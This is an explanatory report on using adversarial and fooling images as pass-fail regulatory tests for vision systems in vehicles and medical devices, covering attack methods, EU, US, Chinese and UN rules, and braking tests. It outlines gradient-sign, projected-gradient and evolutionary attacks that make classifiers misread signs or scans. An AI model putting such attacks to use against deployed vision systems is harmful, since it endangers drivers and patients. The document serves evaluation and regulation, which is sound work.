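# Adversarial and unrecognisable images as pass-fail safety tests for vision systems in vehicles and medical devices

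## Images that fool vision systems, and what a conformity test must do

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Carmakers use classifiers and related programs to find traffic signs and pedestrians in camera images, and medical device makers use them to flag tumours in scans or disease in photographs of the retina. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights that engineers fit to labelled examples. They do well on ordinary pictures but make mistakes on two kinds of unusual picture. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a vision system give a wrong answer. An unrecognisable image, which some papers call a fooling image, is a pattern that a classifier labels with high confidence even though people see no object in it.

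Manufacturers use conformity assessment to show that vehicles and medical devices meet legal requirements before sale. A regulator could add a set of adversarial and unrecognisable images to this assessment and reject products that get too many wrong. Whether this would be a sound test depends on how the images are produced and what a pass-fail test must do.

### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic and ends with one number per class, the class score. Scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

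pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Here zᵢ is the score of class i, pᵢ is its confidence and k is the number of classes. Take a sign reader with three classes:

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Speed limit | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Give way | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The confidences depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from each score, which gives −6, −8 and −9, does not change them. The classifier can therefore give "stop" a confidence of 0.844 even when every class has a low score. Because the three confidences must add up to 1, the formula cannot assign any confidence to "none of these".

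*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the softmax output as a distribution over labels given the picture and the training set. Because the output depends on the training set, a confidence of 0.844 need not mean that the answer is right 84 times in 100, especially on pictures unlike those in the training set.

Classification gives one answer for a whole picture, but a vehicle usually needs more. Object detection returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and the software drops boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a car can separate road from pavement or a radiology program can trace the edge of a tumour. A detector can name the wrong thing, as a classifier can, but it can also miss a child, report a child where there is none, or put the box in the wrong lane.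 A segmentation program can get 99% of pixels right and still miss a small tumour. The founding research on fooling images mostly concerns classification, so anyone who applies it to cars has to decide which of these errors the test will count.

### Adversarial images

Szegedy and colleagues produced the first adversarial images for deep networks. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r that label. For every picture they tried, on every network they studied, they found a nearly identical picture that the network got wrong. In their work with handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as strong left none. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's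 taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and credit Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the optimisation method in 2013.

Later work mostly turns the problem round. It fixes the size of the change and looks for the worst picture within it. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's task is to

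maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε

where y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the confidence in the correct class falls. A common choice is L = −ln(p), with p the confidence in the correct class. For the stop sign above, the loss is 0.17. If an attack shifts the scores to 3, 5 and 1, confidence in "stop" drops to 0.117, the loss rises to 2.14, and the classifier reports a speed limit at 0.867.

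The perturbation limit ε is only meaningful with a specified distance measure. Mądry and colleagues limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance), while Szegedy and colleagues measured the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). Both measures approximate "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that fuller notions of perceptual similarity still need to be worked out.

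A fast way of finding such changes came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With access to the weights, a computer can work out the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by ε in its harmful direction, all at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

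With ε = 0.25 on digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. On photographs, a step of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Changing every value by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by ε × m × n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and ε of 0.007, the score rises by more than 10, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel.

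The one-step attack was designed for speed, not to find the best attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. The repeated form, projected gradient descent, takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again, moving any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The tester runs it from several random starting points and keeps the result that is worst for the model. It remains the standard attack for judging defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Theorists still study the weakness it exploits, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

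Mądry and colleagues restarted the projected gradient descent attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. They also conceded that isolated worse points could exist, and that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst one. A regulator can therefore treat a wrong answer within the limit on image changes as proof that the product has the weakness, but cannot treat a failed search as proof that it doesn't. Worst-case robustness, the share of test images that a system gets right under every attack tried, has the same limitation because it doesn't cover untried attacks.

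### What the tester may see

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which a manufacturer may be unwilling to hand over. White-box testing gives the tester access to the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of any defences, which allows adaptive attacks designed against the particular system and defence under test. They justify studying such a well-informed attacker as a way to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Black-box testing gives the tester access only to inputs and outputs, and its attacks are closer to what an outsider could do.

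The choice of attack changes the score considerably. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It got 46% right against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% in the black-box setting, where the attacker prepares images on a different network and hopes they also fool the target. With a pass mark of 60%, the network would have failed the white-box test and passed the black-box one.

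It is hard to predict how well adversarial images made for one network will fool another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six networks and fed them to the other five. The share that misled the new network ranged from 2% to 87%. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the spread is a problem for the simplest kind of test, in which every manufacturer's product must label the same fixed set of images. That set may be hard for networks that resemble the one it was made for and trivial for the rest. The alternative is to fix the attack method and generate new images against each product, but then the test differs somewhat from product to product.

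### Unrecognisable images and rejection

The search for an unrecognisable image drives up the model's confidence in some class, which *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reported can reach 99.99%. Because the image is not an altered version of an original, there is no distance to keep below ε, and because people see no object in it, there is no correct class to put into the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues call such pictures "rubbish class examples" and say the correct output depends on the system's design. A softmax classifier should spread its confidence almost evenly over the classes, while a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers should all report close to zero. They also mention an older remedy, which is to add an extra output for rubbish. This is one form of rejection, in which a system leaves an input unclassified because it identifies the input as unfit or unfamiliar. Another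 form is to reject any input whose highest confidence falls below a threshold.

A confidence threshold gives little protection against adversarial images. In the digit experiment, mistakes came with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let through at least three quarters of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which gives high confidence only close to particular points, on images made by the same kind of attack. It got 55.4% of them wrong, but at an average confidence of 1.2%, so a threshold would have caught most of the errors. However, the network performed poorly in general, with an average confidence of only about 60% on clean digits.

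Whether a refusal should count as a correct answer depends on the product. A scan reader that refuses can pass the image to a radiologist, but a car at motorway speed must act within the next second. A classifier that refused every picture would score perfectly on unrecognisable images but be useless, so the test must also include ordinary pictures.

### What a pass-fail test needs

ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A draft ISO/IEC standard adds that an assessment scheme must describe the object being assessed, identify the requirements and provide the method. Even writing the requirements is hard for software that learns from data. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers used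 to write a program's rules, whereas a network derives them from data. They knew of no way at the time for a third party to certify such software.

For example, a requirement might be that a sign classifier, in the software version offered for sale, must correctly label at least 90% of 1,000 photographs after a forty-step white-box attack that can change each pixel by at most ε = 8/255, with refusals counted as errors. These numbers are invented, and the 90% is the pass mark. If any clause were missing, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts.

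Chance still affects the result. If the laboratory draws 1,000 fresh photographs each time, the score of a product whose true rate is 91% will vary by about one percentage point either way, and the product will fail about one time in eight. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) warns in general terms that a gap between a result and a specified value may be only random error, in which case it doesn't establish a real deviation.

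The same standard distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement among results when one operator applies one method to identical items in one laboratory within a short time. Reproducibility is agreement between laboratories with different operators and equipment. An image test could easily be repeatable but not reproducible. If one laboratory runs a single gradient step and another runs forty steps from ten starting points, each could get consistent scores while the two disagree about whether the product passes. JCGM, the international committee that produces the standard vocabulary of measurement, asks that a specification state which conditions changed and which did not. For an attack, these would include the step size, the number of restarts and the computing budget.

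Agreement between laboratories is also weaker evidence of a correct result here than it is in weighing. When laboratories weigh the same object, their errors can fall on both sides of the true weight, so averaging helps. An attack can err only by missing wrong answers that exist within the limit. Apart from chance differences in the photographs drawn, every laboratory therefore errs in the manufacturer's favour, and two that agree may simply have used the same weak attack.

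None of this addresses predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts failures in real use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) separates it from the consistency of scoring, and a test can be perfectly consistent while forecasting nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), drawing on the theory of educational testing, treats validity as a property of how people use a score, not of the test itself. It describes a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, then to the real domain, and finally to a decision. For the sign classifier, the chain runs from 1,000 attacked photographs to other photographs attacked in the same way, then to whatever the car's camera will record on the road, and finally to permission to sell.

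Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set conditions for each step in the inference. To generalise from a test score to similar pictures, the test data must be independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. Photographs altered by an attack can meet these conditions if the originals do, but the score then estimates how often this attack succeeds, not how often the car will misread a sign. It is hard to identify the population from which unrecognisable images are drawn.

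The inference from test results to performance in the real domain is even weaker, including for ordinary accuracy. When researchers recreated ImageNet, the best-known image classification test, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. A pass mark is a claim about how good a model is, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports such claims far less securely than claims about which model is better.

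Suppose a classifier scores 93% and passes. The score might show only how the product handled those photographs under that attack. Or it might show that the product resists small changes in general, that its makers engineered it with care, or that it will hurt fewer people than a product that scored 85%. Each of these conclusions needs more evidence than the one before. The five positions on image tests disagree about how much of that evidence anyone has or needs, and so about what a pass entitles a buyer or regulator to believe.

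## What regulators of vehicles and medical devices require today

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against "adversarial examples", the usual research term for adversarial images and similar inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has listed such inputs among the threats that device makers should consider, and a Chinese review document allows them in test databases. None of these texts sets a pass mark for adversarial examples or mentions unrecognisable images. The closest legal equivalents are a few braking tests in which a vehicle must not brake for a steel plate on the road or for a gap between two parked cars.

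### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Two paragraphs of Article 15 of the EU AI Act are relevant to misleading images. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its output. The attacks makers must address include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

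Which paragraph applies depends on whether someone meant to cause the error. A car's misreading of a stop sign falls under paragraph 5 if a prankster's sticker caused it and under paragraph 4 if low sun did. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical critique, similarly separates adversarial from natural robustness. An unrecognisable image could fall under either paragraph. Someone may have designed it, which would bring it under the wording of paragraph 5, or a broken scanner may have produced a meaningless pattern that the software labels as a tumour.

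Neither paragraph sets a perturbation limit ε, names an attack or states what share of images a product must get right, all of which a tester would need. Makers must take measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate", and those measures may "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A scan reader that mislabels an altered image but warns the radiologist might therefore comply. A test that counted every refusal as an error would be stricter than the law.

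Paragraph 3 requires makers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use, but does not require them to declare worst-case robustness. A hospital will be able to read how often a product is right on ordinary scans, but not how often it is right under attack, unless the maker volunteers the figure. Paragraph 2 directs the Commission to work with metrology bodies and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which the Act does not itself set.

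### Later dates and missing standards

Article 15 does not yet apply to the products covered here, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the earlier date as 2 August 2027. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately. The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up their national authorities.

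If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a scan reader before 2 August 2028, it may go on selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For image software, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a network on new images counts as a significant design change. A maker that expected to fail a robustness test would have a reason to keep its old network, even where a newer one would be better for patients.

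Any detailed tests will probably come through harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that a product which conforms to one meets the corresponding legal requirement. A standard that specified an attack, an ε and a score could turn "appropriate level" into something close to a pass mark without any change to Article 15.

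That work is well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, recounts that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers how a company manages quality, not how well its product resists attack. The rest are still in development, including drafts on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and the evaluation of computer vision (prEN 18281). IEEE 3129, a standard for testing the robustness of image recognition, already exists outside this process, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

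### Medical devices answer to two EU laws

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which predates the AI Act, requires a notified body to check all but the lowest-risk medical devices. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and requires this kind of third-party check. Most software that reads scans meets these conditions.

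The trade association MedTech Europe sought to replace this double regime with a single path through device law but failed, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), its response to the political agreement of May 2026. The amendment gave machinery that treatment by moving it from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply in full, to Section B, where they mostly don't. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

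In practice one notified body will assess a device under both device law and the AI Act. The device maker follows the procedure in device law, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements, among them Article 15. The amendment also introduces codes for what each notified body is competent to assess, and one code covers AI systems that process images and video. Some of the bodies that certify software for reading medical scans will therefore have to show that they understand image software, but the code does not require them to run adversarial attacks on it.

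Article 15 might still not apply to some devices. Where device law already gives equivalent or better protection, the Commission may limit the application of specific AI Act requirements, and it must adopt the acts setting out those limits by 2 August 2027. EUR-Lex shows that this power covers Articles 9 to 15. The Medical Device Regulation has general requirements on software reliability and security but none specific to adversarial images, so it would be hard to call its protection equivalent on this point. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, another law firm's guide.

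Makers of scan readers and cars cannot use the shortcut that the amendment created for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Under the amendment, a high-risk system counts as meeting that part if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that fall under the Medical Device Regulation or the EU's vehicle safety regulation.

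### FDA guidance and what makers disclose

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA reviews evidence that the maker supplies, and does not run a common set of images through each product. It publishes nonbinding guidance on what that evidence should contain.

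The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software comes closest to addressing adversarial images. Its cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts or modifies inputs so that the model misclassifies them, alongside threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models. The draft asks makers to explain how they address the threats relevant to their device, but lets them choose the attack, the size of the change to the input and the result that counts as good enough.

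A separate FDA guidance on cybersecurity, reissued in 2025, covers connected devices more generally. The 2022 law underlying it requires makers of such devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of their software components. The guidance recommends penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds the software large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz testing is a poor way to find adversarial images, because an altered scan is a valid file that leads the software to a wrong diagnosis without crashing it. Random changes are also far less effective at causing errors than tailored ones, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with images of digits.

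The public record suggests that robustness evidence of any kind is often missing. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 1,105 public FDA summaries for AI-enabled devices from 2021 to 2025 and excluded 586 that showed no evidence on any of six principles of trustworthy AI. Seven researchers reviewed the remaining 519 and found evidence of robustness in 299, or 57.6% of those reviewed and 27% of all those retrieved.

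The criteria for inclusion were loose. Stress testing, estimates of uncertainty, the handling of missing data, tolerance of noise, and tests on scans acquired in different ways all counted as robustness evidence. Most of the evidence concerned repeatability, reproducibility and test–retest reliability. A device can score perfectly on all three and still be easy to fool, because it may give the same wrong answer every time it is given the same altered scan.

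| Group of summaries | Share with robustness evidence |
|---|---|
| All 519 analysed | 57.6% |
| Ophthalmic devices | 80.0% |
| Radiology devices | 59.4% |
| Cardiovascular devices | 50.0% |
| Lowest year, 2021–2025 | 50.3% |
| Highest year, 2021–2025 | 67.5% |

Salih and colleagues do not report how many makers tested adversarial images. Their published search terms include "robustness" and "repeatability" but not "adversarial", although they also checked by hand some summaries that contained none of the terms. The 27% is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of summaries that could describe such a test, and the true share is probably much smaller. The figures measure public disclosure rather than device quality, and Salih and colleagues caution that a maker's confidential submission to the FDA may have included evidence that the public summary left out.

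### Adversarial samples in Chinese test databases

China's device regulator published *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, its review points for deep-learning software that helps doctors make decisions, in July 2019. The document names the two main clinical risks as false negatives, where the software misses a disease, and false positives, where it finds one that isn't there. It requires makers to evaluate robustness as well as error rates and repeatability.

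Under the review points, a maker may use a third-party test database to confirm that its software works if the database meets six conditions. One condition is diversity, which means the data must come from several clinical institutions and may include a "suitable proportion" of adversarial samples for judging robustness, so long as this is ethical. The review points do not define an adversarial sample or specify what proportion is suitable or what score is good enough.

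Recognised authorities in the clinical field must also help create the database. Its managers must keep it closed, make it much larger than the set used in any one test, and replace part of it at regular intervals. For each test they draw cases at random in proportion to the database's make-up, which must match the real pattern of the disease. Public databases may help a maker measure performance but cannot be used for this confirmation, because anyone can view them.

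Adversarial images fit poorly into this design. A test set that mirrors the real pattern of a disease gives an estimate of how the software will perform in hospitals. Altered images have no natural frequency among patients, so including them skews that estimate unless the tester reports their results separately. A stored set of altered images is also fixed, so it may be much harder for some networks than for others.

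China has issued more guidance since the 2019 points. Zhou's *Analysis of China's Guidelines for Registration Review of AI Medical Devices* dates a broader guideline to 9 March 2022, and reviewers have since added documents on particular products. One of these, *磁共振成像系统人工智能软件功能审评要点*, on AI in magnetic resonance scanners, states that it is not compulsory. Applicants may use other methods if they supply detailed evidence that these satisfy the regulations. *Data-Driven Analysis of AI in Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) found only 43 AI-enabled devices in the regulator's database, 32 of which used deep learning.

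### Why vehicles fall mainly under type approval

Cars reach the EU market through type approval. A national authority examines and tests examples of a new model against detailed technical regulations, and its approval then covers every car of that type. Medical device law instead states broad requirements and leaves notified bodies to judge whether the maker has met them. The AI Act's high-risk rules resemble device law, and legislators did not want to add them to a type-approval system that already had its own tests and authorities.

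The AI Act lists vehicles in Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. Instead, when the European Commission adopts certain rules under the vehicle safety regulation for AI that serves as a safety component, the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account", according to the Commission's *Article 109* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the same clause for the type-approval regulation.

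"Taken into account" is a weak duty. It began only on 27 July 2026, so earlier rules, such as the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, did not have to reflect it. The amendment that moved machinery to Section B also required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, but carmakers face no such date.

Much of the technical detail comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations the EU, Japan and many other countries apply. Under its Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, a carmaker must first obtain a certificate showing that its cybersecurity management system can identify and handle threats over a vehicle's life. For each new vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle.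 The regulation contains no set of test images and no pass score, though a carmaker's risk assessment could well include altered road signs. Regulation No. 156 governs software updates, including those that deliver a retrained network.

For automated driving, Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention, and since 2023 it has allowed them at up to 130 km/h. The tests use real obstacles: a stopped car, a pedestrian in the lane, another vehicle cutting in. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It relies on audits, physical tests, monitoring on the road and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. ISO's safety standards for road vehicles likewise leave it to the maker to analyse scenes that could mislead the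 system.

*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticised this approach. It described UN vehicle tests as black-box methods that ensure a minimum of safety but do not cover every principle of trustworthy AI, and it reported that experts regarded adversarial examples as the main threat to automated vehicles. It called for test procedures that address weaknesses specific to AI. The UN rules have changed since then, but mostly to put more emphasis on auditing the carmaker.

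American carmakers don't need approval before selling a vehicle. They certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some of those vehicles and tests them. No federal standard covers vehicle cybersecurity, but NHTSA's voluntary 2022 best practices advise manufacturers to consider the risks of altered road signs and of signals that cause false positives in machine learning. Such signals are similar to unrecognisable images, which also make a system report something that isn't there.

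### Tests for braking at nothing

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't. It can also brake when there is no hazard, which at motorway speed risks a rear-end collision. Regulators test for this with scenes built to mislead the sensors, and fail vehicles that react to them.

The American tests are part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 and which most new cars and light trucks must meet by September 2029. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The plate can return a strong radar signal, and a radar that measures height poorly may not distinguish a plate on the ground from the back of a stationary truck. In the other test, the car drives between two parked cars with plenty of room to pass. A sensor that locates objects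 imprecisely from side to side may place one of the parked cars in the moving car's path, or merge the two into a single object there.

The original version of UN Regulation No. 131, which covers trucks and buses, used the same gap at a lower speed but with a stricter criterion.

| Test | Scene | Speed | The vehicle fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steel plate | Plate 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, flat on the road | 80 km/h | automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more |
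| US pass-through | Two parked cars 4.5 m apart | 80 km/h | automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more |
| UN Regulation No. 131 | Two parked cars 4.5 m apart | 50 km/h | it gives a collision warning or starts emergency braking |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Braking at 0.25 g slows a vehicle by nearly 9 km/h every second, which a following driver would notice. The American rule measures braking beyond what the driver applies, because the tester runs each scene both with and without pressing the brake. A car may brake slightly for the plate and still pass the American test, but a truck fails the UN test if it even sounds a warning.

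The UN's rules for ordinary cars and vans are looser. Regulation No. 152 requires manufacturers to design their systems to avoid needless braking, and the testing body assesses this against a list of scenarios instead of relying on a single pass-fail track test. This lets the assessor consider more situations, but makes two assessors less likely to agree.

These two false-activation tests solve several of the problems that an image test would face. The right answer is obvious, since no careful driver would brake for a flat plate. The scene, the speed and the limit are specified, so two laboratories should reach the same verdict. The same standards also require vehicles to brake when they should, so a system that never braked would pass both false-activation tests but fail the rest. The American rule, for example, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 km/h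 and to stop for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

These tests are narrow, though. NHTSA acknowledged when it made the rule that two scenes set only a minimum and cannot rule out false braking elsewhere. Both scenes occur on ordinary roads, and nobody searched for the particular plate or gap most likely to make a given car brake falsely. Attacks on neural networks involve that kind of search. The American tests also don't check how the software classifies what it detects. It could identify the plate as a truck with 99% confidence, and the car would still pass if another part of the system kept it from braking.

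## The case for failing products that name unrecognisable images

A regulator could fail any vision product that reports a stop sign or a tumour in a pattern where people see no object. The American test applies the same principle to braking, since a car fails if it brakes for a steel plate when the road ahead is clear. The reason for such a rule is that products use confidence scores as a safeguard. A car's software drops detections that score below a threshold, and scan-reading software may send its less certain cases to a radiologist. Both safeguards work only if confidence falls when the picture contains little evidence. If scan-reading software reports a tumour with 99% confidence in a pattern that contains no anatomy, its confidence doesn't fall in this way, and no safety function should rely on its scores.

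Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call low confidence on unfamiliar inputs a minimal requirement for any classifier. In their view, a car should respond to such an input by turning to other sensors, and a doctor should check any diagnosis based on one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, surveyed research on software that monitors a vision system for failures. They warn that raw output scores cannot be used to detect these failures, because a model can be wrong with high confidence.

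A regulator who tests with unrecognisable images also doesn't have to set the perturbation limit ε, which is the hardest choice in an adversarial test. The argument treats the pattern as evidence about the system's score, so it doesn't depend on an attacker or on a car meeting the pattern on the road.

### The first evolved patterns

Research on these images began with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who had hoped to evolve pictures that people would recognise. They used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits from the 60,000 images in the MNIST dataset, and it misclassified 0.94% of ordinary test images. AlexNet had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 1.3 million photographs, and it misclassified 42.6% of ordinary test images.

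Their search method, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. If the network gives the altered image a higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's archived image, the altered image replaces the archived one. An image evolving towards one class can therefore become the best image for another. The search uses only the network's confidences, so a tester could run it as a black-box test.

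Nguyen and colleagues stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each pixel's colour from its position. The network can combine sine waves, which make a pattern repeat, with bell curves, which make it symmetrical. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, so the encoding alone does not explain why the evolved images meant nothing to people.

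| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the least successful combination, static tested on AlexNet, produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. A third method, gradient ascent, needs the network's weights. It starts from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. It reached 99.99% confidence with pictures that were mostly unrecognisable.

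Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these networks learn only what separates one class from another. A pattern with some orange and some blue water can score highly as a starfish without having a starfish's shape. The set of images that a network assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the set of real photographs of that class. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model, which also estimates how probable the image is, might be harder to fool. Hein and colleagues are less hopeful, because later work found that such models can rate images from outside their training data as highly probable.

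The evolutionary algorithm had the least success producing images that AlexNet confidently labelled as breeds of dog or cat. One possible reason is that ImageNet holds more training pictures of these animals. Another is that softmax makes similar breeds compete, so a pattern that resembles one spaniel also resembles others, which lowers the network's confidence in each. If the second reason is right, a product with many similar classes may do better on this test than one that only distinguishes "tumour" from "no tumour", even if it is no better at recognising that a picture shows nothing identifiable.

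### Transfer and retraining

The patterns fooled other networks only some of the time. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64.4% of the patterns evolved against one of them. Both gave at least 99% confidence on only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for about 19%. A stored set of patterns would therefore test products as unevenly as a stored set of adversarial images.

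Combining networks did not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three networks and evolved patterns against the average. After 4,000 generations, they had patterns that reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

They also tried to make a network harder to fool by putting patterns that had fooled it in an extra "fooling" class and retraining. They then evolved new patterns against the retrained network. On MNIST, the retraining failed. After repeated rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, yet new patterns still reached a median confidence of 99.15% against the fifteenth network.

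On ImageNet, one round of retraining on fooling images cut the network's median confidence in new ones from 88.1% to 11.7%. That round used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class had, and retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling class, which suggests that it had learned to spot a drawing style. A maker could use such retraining to pass a test made of CPPN patterns with a product that static could still fool.

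### Whether people really see nothing

Calling an image unrecognisable implies that people can't recognise it, but researchers had seldom tested this. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN patterns to 200 people online. For each pattern, participants saw the label a machine had given it and another drawn at random from the same set, and guessed which was the machine's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When other participants were asked what each picture was and chose from all 48 labels, 90% of them matched the machine's labels more often than chance. Results were also above chance for eight images that looked like television static.

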